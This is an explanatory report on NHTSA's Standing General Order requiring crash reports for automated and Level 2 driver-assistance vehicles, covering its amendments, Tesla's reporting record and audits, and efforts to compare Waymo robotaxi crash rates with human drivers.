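# The NHTSA Standing General Order on Crash Reporting for Automated Vehicles

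## What the order requires and how a crash becomes a report

Standing General Order 2021-01 requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that were driving themselves, or that were steering and controlling their own speed while a human driver supervised. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, issued the order on 29 June 2021 and has amended it in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025.

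The United States has no other national source of data on these crashes, so people use the reports in many ways, including to compare manufacturers. NHTSA intends a narrower use. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in the government's official journal, calls the order "an early-warning mechanism". A company files a short account of a crash, and agency staff decide whether to look further. This purpose explains much of the design that would otherwise look odd.

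### Why NHTSA used an order

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires manufacturers to keep their vehicles free of defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, and to recall vehicles that have such defects. Section 30166(g) of title 49 of the US Code lets NHTSA check compliance by requiring, "by general or special order, any person to file reports".

A federal agency normally has to make a rule to bind a whole industry, which means publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a final text. Section 30166(g) let NHTSA skip those steps. NHTSA served an order on the companies named in an attached list, and service created their duty to report. But the order binds only those companies and expires after three years, which is one reason NHTSA now plans to turn it into a regulation.

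NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a justification written for the White House budget office, describes the gaps in the agency's existing system, called early warning reporting. Manufacturers file these reports only once a quarter, and only on a limited set of deaths and injuries. They don't have to report a fatal crash unless a third party has made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports do not identify vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 assistance. Companies that operate self-driving vehicles but don't make them are not required to report at all, and small manufacturers don't have to report injuries. Quarterly reports also usually arrived too late for NHTSA to send investigators to a crash while there was still something to inspect.

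### Which vehicles and which companies

The order borrows its categories from SAE International, an engineering body that grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5.

- At **Level 1** the car helps with either steering or speed, but not both at once. The order does not cover it.
- At **Level 2** the car controls both at once under some circumstances, and the driver must keep watching the road throughout.
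- At **Level 3** the car does all the driving under some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when it signals for help.
- At **Level 4** the car does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human on standby. Robotaxis use Level 4.
- At **Level 5** it can drive anywhere.

The order defines an automated driving system (ADS) as one at Levels 3 to 5. Prototypes are classified by the level their developer intends them to reach, so a test car intended to drive itself already counts as an ADS vehicle, even with a safety driver at the wheel.

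NHTSA's original *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gives separate reasons for covering each group. NHTSA was concerned about ADS because software now makes the driving decisions and updates keep changing that software. With Level 2 systems, its concern was the unusual split of responsibility between car and driver. A driver who trusts the system too much is misusing it, but if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse, it may still amount to a safety defect.

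The current order names 106 companies as "reporting entities." They include vehicle manufacturers such as Ford, equipment and software suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA, and operators of self-driving fleets. The first list had 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It included Apple and the robotaxi company Cruise, which are no longer listed. Individual car owners and independent dealers have no duties under the order, and neither does a new company until NHTSA adds it to the list and serves it with the order.

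### What counts as a crash, and when the clock starts

Three definitions do most of the work, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) makes all three deliberately wide.

A **crash** is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it braked or swerved in a way that allegedly contributed to a collision between two other cars.

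A system counts as **engaged** if it was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed or interrupted attempt to switch it on in that window also counts. So if the system hands control back ten seconds before impact, the company cannot leave the crash out on the ground that a human was driving. NHTSA justifies the 30 seconds as allowing for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control.

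**Notice** is information about a crash or an alleged crash, from any source and in any form. It can be data from the vehicle, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice, whether or not it has verified anything. If a driver writes three weeks after a crash to say that the assistance system was on, the deadline runs from the day the letter arrives, and the company must report even if it thinks the driver is wrong. The one exception is that a company need not report a crash it knows about only from another company's report under the order, if it has nothing material to add.

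This definition gets NHTSA reports earlier but makes them somewhat less accurate. Several people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted independent verification of what companies file. NHTSA refused because checking first would delay the reports, and it wants them while the evidence is fresh. A company must pass on new information it receives but does not have to gather more, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A manufacturer that receives little information from its cars will therefore lawfully report little.

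### Five days, a month, or nothing

A crash on a public road, with the system engaged, needs a report within five calendar days of notice if any of these things happened:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, for instance);
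- an air bag went off;
- a vehicle had to be towed away, but only if the company's vehicle had an ADS.

A death, injury, air bag deployment or vehicle tow counts under the order no matter which person or vehicle in the crash it involves.

That list is complete for Level 2, but ADS companies must also file a monthly report on less serious crashes with property damage. The report is due by the 15th of the month after the month in which the company received notice of the crash. A crash qualifies if the company would reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000. A crash with less damage also qualifies if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or was the striking vehicle.

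To see how the order sorts crashes, suppose that several companies each receive notice of a different crash on Tuesday 10 November 2026. In every case the system was engaged and nobody was hurt.

- A car on Level 2 assistance hits a guardrail and an air bag goes off. The manufacturer owes a five-day report, due on Sunday 15 November. Other deadlines under the order move to the next business day when they fall on a weekend, but this one does not.
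- A car on Level 2 assistance hits a guardrail and leaves on a tow truck, with no air bag deployed. The manufacturer owes nothing.
- A robotaxi does exactly the same. Its operator owes a five-day report, due on Sunday 15 November.
- A human driver bumps into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and does $800 of damage. No report is due, because the damage is under $1,000, two vehicles were involved and the robotaxi struck nothing.
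- The same bump does $1,200 of damage. The operator owes a monthly report by 15 December.

Small changes in the facts can move a crash to a different reporting category. If the driver in the $800 case goes to hospital, the operator has five days to report the crash. If the robotaxi rolls into the other car instead, and the damage is still $800, the crash belongs in a monthly report.

NHTSA set the damage rule to filter out cases like the $800 one, in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS vehicle and causes little damage. The agency concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary (a robotaxi might stop somewhere no human would), but says it will still see the serious examples and can find others through consumer complaints and the press. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but a pattern of odd stops and minor collisions could build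 up for some time without appearing in the data.

### After the first report

Only five-day reports need updating, and only when the company receives materially new information about one of nine fields. These fields include whether the system was engaged, how severe the worst alleged injury was, and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. The update is due by the 15th of the following month. If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, such as the carmaker and the software developer, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

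NHTSA publishes the reports every month as data files. It withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash, along with other personal information. Companies may ask the agency to withhold more as confidential business information, but only in three fields: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions its system is built to handle), and the narrative. NHTSA decided in advance that nothing else on the form could qualify, since police reports and public crash databases already contain that kind of information.

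Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields on the form, but one of them is the narrative, which describes what happened. To protect part of the narrative, a company must put brackets around the specific words and send a separate request with supporting reasons. NHTSA then keeps those words out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the request. Companies vary widely in how much they redact.

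A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue to force a response.

### How the four versions differ

In August 2021, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved companies from an interactive PDF form to a new web portal but left their reporting duties unchanged. NHTSA made the substantive changes in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and again in 2025.

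| | June 2021 | August 2021 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for serious crashes** | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | Same | 1 day, with an update on day 10; 5 days if the only trigger is an air bag or tow-away | 5 days |
| **Triggers for Level 2** | Death, hospital, air bag, tow-away, vulnerable road user involved | Same | Same | Death, hospital, air bag, vulnerable road user struck |
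| **Triggers for ADS** | As for Level 2; all other crashes monthly | Same | Same | As for Level 2, plus tow-away; other crashes monthly if they pass the damage test |
| **Duplicate reports by several companies** | Required | Same | Required | Only if information differs |
| **Empty monthly reports** | Required | Same | Required | Dropped |

An "empty" report was a monthly form confirming that a company had nothing to report. Dropping it saved paperwork but removed a small check. Filing nothing for a month used to breach the order, but now it looks the same as having had no crashes.

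The order now requires that a vulnerable road user be "struck" rather than merely "involved" for this trigger to apply. Under the earlier versions, if a pedestrian stepped into the road and allegedly caused two cars to collide, the crash was reportable within a day even if neither car touched the pedestrian. Such a crash must now meet another criterion to be reportable.

The 2023 version also expanded the definition of "engaged" to include failed attempts to switch the system on. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023), a law firm's summary, described the amendments as responding to industry concerns and putting in writing some of what NHTSA already required in practice.

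The five invented crashes show how much the order has narrowed. Both the 2021 and 2023 texts would have required reports on all five, with the first three due by Wednesday 11 November under the 2021 text and by Sunday 15 November under the 2023 text. The order now requires reports on only three of the five.

### From one day to five

Dropping the one-day deadline was the most debatable change of 2025, because NHTSA had once defended that deadline. NHTSA (2021) argued in a December statement for the budget office that one-day reports gave it prompt notice of crashes that might justify immediate follow-up. It was already planning to allow five days for crashes with only an air bag deployment or a tow-away. It made that change in 2023 but kept the one-day deadline for crashes involving a death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user.

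By 2026, NHTSA had changed its view of the one-day rule. It wrote that the rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. It added that most companies contact it directly and immediately after a particularly noteworthy crash, regardless of what the order requires. Companies had also complained that a report written in a day was more likely to contain mistakes.

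The point about follow-up is reasonable, since there is little sense in requiring a report days before anyone reads it. But it depends on how fast NHTSA was working, and an agency with more staff might have drawn the opposite conclusion. The point about direct contact is weaker. NHTSA doesn't say how many companies it means by "most", and a company with something to hide is both the least likely to contact the agency and the kind of company a legal deadline is meant for. NHTSA also still argues that valuable information may be lost if a report takes longer than five days, but it is not obvious why skid marks and vehicle data would last that long and then be lost.

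In 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, asked NHTSA to give companies five business days to file a report instead of five calendar days. NHTSA declined, saying that a company that wants to avoid a weekend deadline can file early and correct the report later.

### Volume, cost and the renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must estimate the reporting burden and get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it collects this kind of information. NHTSA's estimates for 2026 are the best guide to the program's size.

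NHTSA expects 43 companies to file 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year and 67 companies to file 5,425 initial ADS reports, made up of 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly ones. Updates bring the total to 9,574 submissions. The agency estimates that each takes about two hours, with an engineer spending one hour and an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager spending twenty minutes each. The total is 19,208 hours a year, or roughly $2.4 million in labour across the industry. Most reports take the agency about 15 minutes to review.

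The previous estimate was 31,319 hours. Duties that NHTSA abolished account for 5,639 hours of the saving, a little under half. NHTSA attributes the rest to lighter requirements and companies' growing experience. The first estimate, in NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), was lower than both, at 12,539 hours for 8,245 responses, but that document was an emergency request for six months' approval, written before any reports had come in.

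These are averages. For Level 2, dividing 3,704 reports by 43 companies gives 86 each, but NHTSA expects some companies to file many more than others. The agency first called the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate and later said it matched the number of reports it was receiving.

The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. The OMB approval expires separately, and its status is less clear. OMB last approved the collection on 6 March 2023, for three years. On 4 March 2026, two days before that approval was due to expire, NHTSA gave notice that it would seek an "extension" of a currently approved collection. NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from one person, and most supported renewal. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests consumer products, wrote in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated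 Driving Systems* that mandatory incident reporting remains essential to NHTSA's safety work. One commenter wanted Level 2 removed from the order. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and it left the order unchanged.

In its second notice, published on 26 May, NHTSA instead requested the "reinstatement" of a previously approved collection. This suggests that the old approval had lapsed between the two notices, although NHTSA still called the request an extension in its supporting statement to OMB. No record of OMB's decision had been found by early December 2026.

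The gap could matter, because nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB control number. A company facing a penalty for failing to file a report in those months might try that as a defence. Companies still kept reporting, and NHTSA's public files include crashes reported up to 15 May 2026, more than two months after the three years ran out.

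## Driver-assistance crashes and the Tesla record

Most of the crash reports NHTSA receives about Level 2 systems come from Tesla, which sells two of them. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but the driver has to supervise it throughout.

NHTSA first published data from the order in June 2022. By then, carmakers had reported 392 Level 2 crashes from July 2021 to 15 May 2022 under the order's two 2021 versions. Tesla accounted for 273 of them (70%), and Honda came second with 90. Six people died in the 392 crashes.

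By August 2025 Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes, and it accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes in the data. These totals cover all four versions of the order. They deserve some caution because their source, *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa* (thevergetoday.pages.dev), is an unofficial copy of an article in The Verge.

Monthly counts have kept rising. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), an article on the electric vehicle site Electrek, lists 135 Tesla reports for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and 236 for July. The July count was Tesla's highest for any month, even though the current version of the order no longer requires a report for a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people.

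If those four months are typical, Tesla files about 2,400 reports a year, a little under two-thirds of the 3,704 that NHTSA expects from all companies.

### Why Tesla's count is so high

Tesla has many cars on the road with these systems. The December 2023 Autopilot recall covered about 2 million vehicles, and NHTSA now puts the number equipped with FSD at 3.2 million.

Tesla's customers also probably use the systems a great deal. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA described Autopilot as easy to switch on, with few limits on where it can be used. More miles with the system on will mean more crashes with it on, even if the system is no worse than average. But Tesla doesn't publish the mileage data needed to work out how much this affects its crash count.

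When an air bag or seat-belt tensioner fires in a Tesla, the car automatically sends crash data, known as telemetry, to the company over the mobile network. Tesla can see almost at once that there was a crash and whether driver assistance was on, and the five-day deadline starts.

Most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). That can take weeks, and the customer may never mention that the driver-assistance system was on. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal crash investigators contacted the company after a month. Consumer Reports (2026) describes both cases, citing an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

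Tesla's own data also has large gaps. A car with no signal or a broken antenna sends nothing, and Tesla mostly receives data only when an air bag or similar device fires. NHTSA found that air bags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that police record. When a crash sets off none of these devices, Tesla may therefore be no more likely to learn of it than Ford would be with one of its own cars.

### Two makers with the same crash rate

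Suppose makers A and B sell equally safe systems, and their customers drive the same distance using them. Each maker's cars have 100 crashes a year that meet the order's criteria, 60 with an air bag deployment and 40 without.

- **Maker A** has telemetry. It receives data from 54 of the 60 air bag crashes, and complaints and news stories bring in 8 more. It files 62 reports.
- **Maker B** has none. Owners, lawyers and journalists tell it about 20 of its crashes, and in 12 of those somebody mentions that the system was on. It files 12 reports.

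Maker A looks five times as dangerous as Maker B. If A's customers also drove twice as far with the system on, A would file 124 reports to B's 12, even though the two systems would still be equally safe per mile. If B's system instead crashed three times as often as A's over the same distance, B would file 36 reports to A's 62 and still look safer.

Tesla's share of the reports does not show that Autopilot crashes more often per mile than Honda's or Ford's system. A competitor's low number of reports doesn't show that its system is safe, because the company may not have heard about the crashes. The rise between March and July 2026 doesn't show that Tesla's software got worse, since more cars or more driving could also have caused it.

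NHTSA wrote in 2024 that telemetry does not fully account for the gap between Tesla and other makers. Telemetry is least able to explain the gap in fatal crashes, because a death usually brings police, reporters and lawyers, which makes a maker without telemetry more likely to hear about it. The two Ford cases show that makers cannot rely on these sources even when someone dies.

A report that the system was engaged also doesn't mean the system caused the crash. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas and driver assistance since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). Three weeks later, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggested the software was not to blame (Associated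 Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). Such a crash must still be reported if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

### From crash reports to the Autopilot recall

NHTSA acted on Autopilot without needing a crash rate. It began investigating after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working, and in June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

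The staff analyzed the first 446 crashes in detail, using video, vehicle logs and crash recorders. The other 510 were reported under the order between August 2022 and August 2023. For these, the staff relied mostly on Tesla's narratives, though they also had video and logs for some.

| What NHTSA found | Detailed batch | Order batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
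| Tesla lost grip and control | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver seemingly switched off the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Too little data to tell | 66 | 65 | 131 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| **All crashes** | **446** | **510** | **956** |

The first three rows add up to the 467 crashes that NHTSA treated as relevant. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.

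NHTSA received reports of between 216 and 421 of the 467 crashes through the order. The lower figure is the number in the order batch, and the upper is NHTSA's combined count of crashes from the order or media reports. Tesla supplied information on 259 directly, and owners' complaints covered 12. These counts overlap because many crashes reached the agency by more than one route.

The order gave NHTSA a long list of crashes, but the evidence for a defect came from its follow-up investigation. For 109 of the 143 collisions in the first row's detailed batch, investigators had enough data to determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. In 59 of those 109, the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more. In a wider set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA also tested cars and compared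 Autopilot with rival systems. It concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving but too little to keep the driver's attention on the road.

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for every model with Autopilot. The remedy was meant to strengthen the warnings to drivers and make it clearer which mode the car was in. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a new one into whether the recall had worked.

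NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) listed 20 crashes of Teslas that already had the recall fix. NHTSA had learned of most of them through the order, and without it would probably have waited much longer for evidence of crashes after the fix. Preliminary tests of repaired cars had also raised concerns, and Tesla had told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

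### The Full Self-Driving investigations

The clearest case of the order working as an early warning is NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 based on four crash reports filed under the order (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In each crash, a Tesla using FSD had driven into conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. No owner had complained to the agency about the problem.

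NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, two of them through Tesla, and had selected six more recent reports filed under the order to examine. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

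An engineering analysis is typically the step before a recall, as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes. The case was still active on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demands monthly mileage in each driving mode, from manual driving to FSD. So the agency can get the figures it needs to calculate a crash rate, but it has to open an investigation and request them.

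Reports under the order played a smaller part in a second investigation, into whether FSD breaks traffic laws. NHTSA cited 14 of them, along with 62 complaints and 4 media reports. The investigation opened in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million cars, according to a Xinhua story reposted in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla on FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The heavy reliance on complaints makes sense because a car that runs a red light and hits nothing never enters the order's data.

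### Tesla's late reports

Many of Tesla's reports arrived months after the crash, even though telemetry should make it the fastest company to report. NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), on 19 August 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla that October, lists 123 suspect reports. One of them is among the four that started the visibility investigation. That investigation includes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla did not report until 27 June 2024, seven months later. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the system that detects poor visibility. NHTSA gives the two dates together but does not claim that one event led to the other.

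A long gap between a crash and its report does not by itself prove a violation, because the deadline runs from notice, not from the crash. If a faulty part stopped a car from sending its data, Tesla may not have known about the crash. But if the data reached Tesla and its software failed to identify the crash, the company already held the information, and the order's definition of notice covers internal sources. NHTSA asked about both possibilities, requesting a history of outages since August 2021, details of any faulty communication modules, and the date on which Tesla first had notice of each crash.

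NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a newspaper article about it. Tesla had blamed the crash on a drunk driver. The agency also asked what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges that the driver-assistance system was on but the company's data doesn't confirm this. The order requires a report based on the allegation alone.

Besides reporting crashes late, Tesla may have reported too few of them. During the visibility investigation, it described limits in how it stored and labelled data, and NHTSA believes these could have caused underreporting for part of the period. Tesla's count is therefore probably too low as well as hard to compare.

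Tesla sent a first response to the audit on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. No closing report or penalty was publicly known by early December 2026.

### What Tesla withholds

Lambert found that Tesla withheld every field the order allows it to, including the narrative, for all four fatal crashes in July 2026. Tesla also marked each crash "Verified Engaged", meaning its own data confirmed the system was on. The public file therefore showed that driver assistance was in use, but not whether it was Autopilot or FSD, or what it did.

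Journalists have started to fill in details missing from Tesla's crash reports. In September 2026, Electrek introduced a project that matches the details Tesla left visible to police statements and local news (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Lambert matched one July report, which records a left turn at 20 mph, to a crash in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, in which a Tesla being used for rideshare turned across the path of a motorcycle. Both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died.

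*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) linked a redacted report to a crash on Route 55 that killed a school board member. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covered three further cases identified by an ongoing investigation. These matches show the public that the system was on, but not whether it failed, which the narrative might help to explain.

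In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which concerned its answers to the audit, Tesla argued that disclosure would show competitors how its software works and how the company investigates incidents. It added that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. Tesla relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision, under which commercial information is confidential if the owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

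Under that test, the order protects little information, partly because NHTSA refused in advance to give any such assurance for most of the form. The dispute is over the other three fields. The Washington Post has sued NHTSA for withheld crash information, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to block its release.

Tesla's argument is stronger for some fields than for others. A rival could learn something by tracking crashes across software versions, but a statement that a car turned left in front of a motorcycle, which the police had already made public, seems less like a trade secret. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to presume that the details of a crash on a public road are not confidential. NHTSA replied in May 2026 that it is bound by federal law, can't share protected material even with state governments, and would keep reviewing what companies had marked confidential. It did not promise to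 release any particular narratives.

### The dispute over notice and verification

Consumer Reports also complained about companies that don't look for crashes. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to see how its driver assistance performed, but had not designed that program to send crash data. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any maker technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report crashes.

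NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it is not limited to telemetry. That doesn't really answer the objection, since a company still can't report a crash it never learns about. The definition also discourages makers from improving their crash detection, because a maker that detects more crashes will file more reports and attract worse headlines.

Delay was one of several reasons NHTSA gave for refusing independent verification. Some commenters had suggested tamper-proof digital records, but the agency said new hardware or software standards were beyond the scope of a reporting program. It also objected to the cost, and said it already checks police records, news stories and complaints, and investigates where necessary.

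The Autopilot review gives some idea of how rough unverified reports are. Of the 510 crashes in the order batch, NHTSA set aside 50 as unrelated or not fully involving Autopilot, and it could not classify another 65. These problems are manageable for an agency that can demand the logs, but much harder for members of the public working from a redacted spreadsheet. Verification would not help with crashes that companies never report, and NHTSA had to cite a newspaper when it asked Tesla about the crash that killed four people.

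Carmakers pushed in the other direction. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, raised concerns about the definitions, the reporting requirements and NHTSA's estimate of the workload. NHTSA also refused a request to drop Level 2 altogether. The request has some merit because the Level 2 data are uneven, but the visibility investigation supports NHTSA's reason for refusing, since it began with four Level 2 reports and now covers 3.2 million cars.

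## Robotaxi crashes and the difficulty of comparing crash rates

Robotaxi operators usually know when one of their cars has crashed, because the cars carry many sensors and send data back. The uneven detection that distorts the Level 2 figures therefore matters much less for ADS. The main gap in the ADS data is mileage, which the order does not require companies to report, so the data give counts of crashes but not crash rates.

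### Counts without miles

The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox have together filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of Tesla. The post also counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. NHTSA had identified 16 crashes involving Avride, a smaller operator in Texas, by May 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

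Waymo has also driven much further than the others. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, while Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless total at nearly 2 million through September. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other operators publish little or none of theirs.

The yearly totals have the same problem. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis by NHTSA staff, covers 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose 68%, from 295 in 2023 to 495 in 2024, while Waymo's driverless mileage more than quadrupled over the same two years.

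Wiacek's team also looked at which vehicle hit the other. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the ADS vehicle, and in about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged, the ADS vehicle was stopped. These figures don't rule out that robotaxis provoke rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes for no visible reason also gets hit from behind. Finding out requires knowing how often other cars are rear-ended over the same distance.

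### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The most careful independent attempt to calculate a crash rate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It uses reports filed under the order from July 2021 to December 2024, when companies still had to report almost any contact.

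The researchers began with 1,692 records covering all ADS companies. Many were updates or duplicates (General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported every Cruise crash, for example), and removing them left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or weren't crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable narrative, which left 736.

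Human crash figures come from police records, and people don't call the police over a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read all 736 narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They aimed to ignore the company name on the vehicle and the cost of its sensors, since a light impact can break an expensive one. They counted any crash with an air bag deployment as police-reportable. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case without that agreement.

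They judged 80 crashes police-reportable and another 79 "maybe", and kept both groups, for a total of 159. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, and 64 of the 89 involved a car with no human driver in it. Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles:

- **Waymo:** 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- **Human drivers:** 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

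Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

The study also gives a partial answer about rear-end crashes, with no sign that robotaxis are more likely than human-driven cars to be hit from behind. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. That rate is 40% lower, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates (0.35 to 1.03) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The reduction was larger for crashes in which Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle, which happened 91% less often than with human-driven cars.

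### How much the threshold matters

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents in the sample. Crash rate comparisons give very different results depending on whether they count all 372 or only the 25 that the researchers firmly judged police-reportable.

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
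| All in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher | Own, from the study's tables |
| Police-reportable or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| Firmly police-reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower | Own, from the study's tables |

Depending on the comparison, the same Waymo cars on the same roads appear to crash nearly twice as often as human drivers or about one-eighth as often. The top row is the least fair comparison because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes reported to police. It is also the easiest to calculate from NHTSA's file, since it only requires removing duplicate reports and dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven.

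The middle row depends on judgment, which Teoh and colleagues call perhaps the study's main limitation. They found some support for their coding elsewhere in the reports, which recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded as police-reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. Including the maybes raises Waymo's crash rate, so that choice probably doesn't favor the company.

The study found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars involved were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. The study excluded freeways, where Waymo did not drive without a human during those years. It also compared Waymo's service areas with whole urban regions, so the San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland.

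Some of the comparisons rest on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been about half the human rate. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the period, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same mileage, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence of how the fatal crash rates compare.

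The result also does not extend to other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes were therefore more often serious, but the study lacks the mileage needed to calculate how often they happened.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more than five times as many miles. It reports that through June 2026 its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes in which any air bag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

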